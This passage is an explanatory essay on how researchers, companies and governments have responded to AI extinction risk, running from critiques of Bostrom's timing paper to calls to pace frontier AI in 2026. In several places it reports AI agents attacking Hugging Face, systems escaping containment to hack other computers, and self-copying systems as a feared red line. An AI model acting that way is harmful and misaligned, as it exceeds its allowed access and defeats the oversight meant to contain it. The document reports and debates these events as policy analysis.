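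Responses to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* were often hostile. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic objected that besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Others complained that Bostrom had left out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI, and had given too little weight to the chance that ordinary medicine would extend lives without superintelligence.

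The objection about the world ending seems right, and it is especially damaging to the 97 per cent figure. The model treats eight billion deaths in one day as no worse than eight billion deaths spread over a century, as long as people lose the same number of years of life. But someone who dies at 80 usually leaves behind children, friends and a country that will carry on. Bostrom replied in the discussion that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out.

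His earlier, impersonal reasoning leads to nearly the opposite advice about waiting. In 2013, he wrote that a delay of even several million years would be brief compared with what was at stake. If the future lasts a billion years, postponing it by one year loses about a billionth of its value. Leaving other dangers aside, it would be worth waiting a year for any cut in risk greater than a ten-millionth of one percentage point.

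## Extinction risk in public statements and research funding since 2023

Since 2023, AI researchers and company heads have argued in short public statements that extinction risk should be a priority, citing dangers to people alive today. Hardly anyone outside philosophy bases the argument on $10^{16}$ future lives. In most of the early statements, they asked for attention and research money. By 2026, many of the same people wanted companies to develop AI more slowly.

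### Extinction as a global priority

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computer science with Hinton and LeCun, signed it. Musk also signed, but no other leader of an AI company did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The letter did not change the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

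Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. They agreed with Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kasirzadeh signed too, although she describes the danger as gradual. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

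The statement mentions no harm from AI except extinction and does not commit its signatories to any specific action, so both people who wanted to halt AI and people who were about to sell it could sign. In the press release, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, distinguished "immediate AI risks", including misinformation and disempowerment, from the threat to human existence. On the human-centred reading, permanent disempowerment belongs with the threat to human existence.

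In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A year later, they and fellow Turing Award winner Andrew Yao backed a proposal for global safety and verification funds, through which governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for independent research (Fortune, 2024).

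### A ban until the public agrees

In September 2025, about 200 experts and former politicians asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These international rules would ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, such as a system copying itself without human help. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children among the harms they feared.

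A month later the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

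The preamble lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", the loss of freedom, dignity and control, and possible extinction, which together cover nearly everything people fear from losing their place to machines. The condition about public support would keep the ban in place even if every scientist thought a superintelligence was safe, as long as the public didn't want one. Someone who cares only about the value of the future could accept this condition as a check on the scientists, but for someone who cares about self-determination, public support matters in itself.

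The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But nobody yet knows how to meet the scientific condition, so for now it would in effect be a ban.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) reports an American poll that the institute published with the statement. Some 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64 per cent is the better figure to quote, since people can dislike the lack of regulation without opposing superintelligence.

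### From preparing to slow down to slowing down

No head of an AI company had signed the prohibition by October 2025. Some took a position closer to it in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that AI could automate AI research and then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

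The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they were asking it to prepare for a slowdown, not calling for a stop or a pause. The joint text does not mention extinction. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

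The companies responded cautiously. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic welcomed the agreement and Meta declined to comment.

The signatories wanted tools because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would do best by racing even if it knew that all its rivals had slowed down, so an agreement would need penalties. But if each company would rather slow down as long as the others do, inspectors who can prove that they have may be enough.

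Amodei starts with inspectors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that companies must improve their models more slowly, and proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with much the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
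3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" without endorsing any particular policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow after that. This damage would approach the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise but fall far short of extinction.

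He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Studying those models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late, once researchers have the system itself to work on.

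This also explains why money is no longer the main request. Suppose a safety problem takes three years of experiments, each of which depends on the one before, and dangerous systems are a year away. Tripling the budget would pay for more experiments at once, but it wouldn't shorten the sequence to a year. Delaying the systems could give the researchers time to finish.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. He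 adds that a leading company that competes on safety also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence.

### The scientists' call for containment

In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Developers would at first have to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks. The signatories think companies should try to make models behave well but shouldn't rely on them doing so, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

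The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh compared the register to air accident investigations, which let a whole industry learn from one crash. He also said that basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment, could have prevented some of the recent breaches.

LeCun, who did not sign, regards the breaches mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of existential risk. The signatories partly agree with him about the cause. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But they conclude that if companies can't contain today's systems because of ordinary carelessness, there is little reason to trust them with much more capable ones.

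| Statement | Harm named | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | Global priority, with no measure specified |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of dignity and control, extinction | Prohibition of superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI progress that people can't understand or control | American support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing down |
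| Amodei, September 2026 | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Slower improvement of AI models, checked by outside evaluators |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | AI systems that escape containment and attack other computers | International body, containment standards and a register of incidents |

The company employees and the October scientists ask for more definite measures than the 2023 signatories did, but they name less extreme harms. That is probably sensible, because a minister who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still want to stop it from hacking hospitals. However, measures against escaped hacking agents do little about the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen without any agent escaping.

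### Safety research beside the data centres

Nobody publishes complete accounts of what the world spends on AI safety research, so the best recent estimate is a count of people. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, put the field at about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. If each person costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess at salary and overheads, the total is

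$$1{,}100 \times \$300{,}000 = \$330 \text{ million a year}$$

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. At the original rate, the four companies would spend $330 million about every four hours.

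The two figures cover different kinds of spending. Capital spending pays for land, buildings, power equipment and chips, but not most researchers' salaries. Some of it serves ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. The safety estimate is almost entirely spending on people. It leaves out computing power for large experiments, ordinary cybersecurity, and most work on bias or privacy.

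The figure for safety research is also out of date. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, without saying how much would go to each. But even if the true figure for safety research were ten times as high, it would be less than 0.5 per cent of the four companies' capital spending.

This supports one premise of the expected-value argument, that few people work on the problem. It doesn't show how much good another billion dollars would do. New researchers need training and useful projects, and a field whose funding suddenly doubled might spend much of the first year hiring. It would be better to compare safety spending with the third of research budgets that Bengio and Hinton asked for than with capital spending, but companies don't publish the figures outsiders would need to do this.

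### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have objected since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors argued in reply to the pause letter that the real dangers were exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. In November 2026 the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein attributed the danger to "technofascists" rather than software, according to Common Dreams.

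The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

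People worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about immediate ones. Among the general public, then, worrying about one danger doesn't seem to reduce worry about another.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but budgets and laws work differently. A ministry can't spend the same money on both bias and extinction, even though a person can worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi measured what ordinary people said soon after reading headlines. They did not study the officials who allocate research funds, the editors who decide what to print, or the effect of reading such headlines for years.

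In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This looks more like what the critics feared, but the institute's remit also includes crimes such as fraud and child abuse, which are present harms, so concern about extinction did not simply displace them. The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of risk, with rules against discrimination and manipulation as well as duties for the developers of the most powerful models.

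Some measures help with both kinds of harm. Evaluators inside a company could look for discrimination as well as deception, and a public register of incidents would help anyone an AI system had injured.

### Whether companies gain from the warnings

When the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. Warnings may also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't.

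Some evidence supports this suspicion. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing when Amodei published his September essay, according to Outlook India. LeCun had earlier called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while trying to build it. Company leaders signed a statement that required nothing of them but did not sign the call for a prohibition. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

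In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

Many of those who give the warnings, however, have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio works at a university. They and thousands of others signed the call for a prohibition that would block the companies' plans. Warnings can also go against the companies' commercial interests. Altman said, according to Axios, that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

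Amodei's plan could serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and limiting the pace of development tends to keep the leading companies ahead. He may be sincere about the danger and still prefer remedies that are acceptable to Anthropic. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to examine what companies propose, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, since Hinton and Bengio warn about it independently of Anthropic.

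### How governments have responded

Governments agreed most readily on steps that required little of them. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test AI models. But in 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and on his first day back in office in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety.

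In September 2026, Trump also rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China was no more enthusiastic, and the state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He thinks China might otherwise use a slowdown to overtake the United States, but the restrictions give China a reason to refuse to slow down.

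The White House did accept weaker measures. At the end of September, it signed an accord on voluntary safety measures with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. The United States and China also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 11 October, the Trump administration stopped blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA.

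Elsewhere, governments have mostly relied on existing measures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his counterparts from the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a council to evaluate models, but it was only an idea. Governments would also have to create the body that the 400 scientists want, and the scientists' letter gives it no legal power.

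In September, the legislators who led the writing of three US state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that pacing AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That month, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI.

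In late November, after Wang warned about a handover to AI, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said action couldn't wait until 2027. Trump could veto any resulting bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
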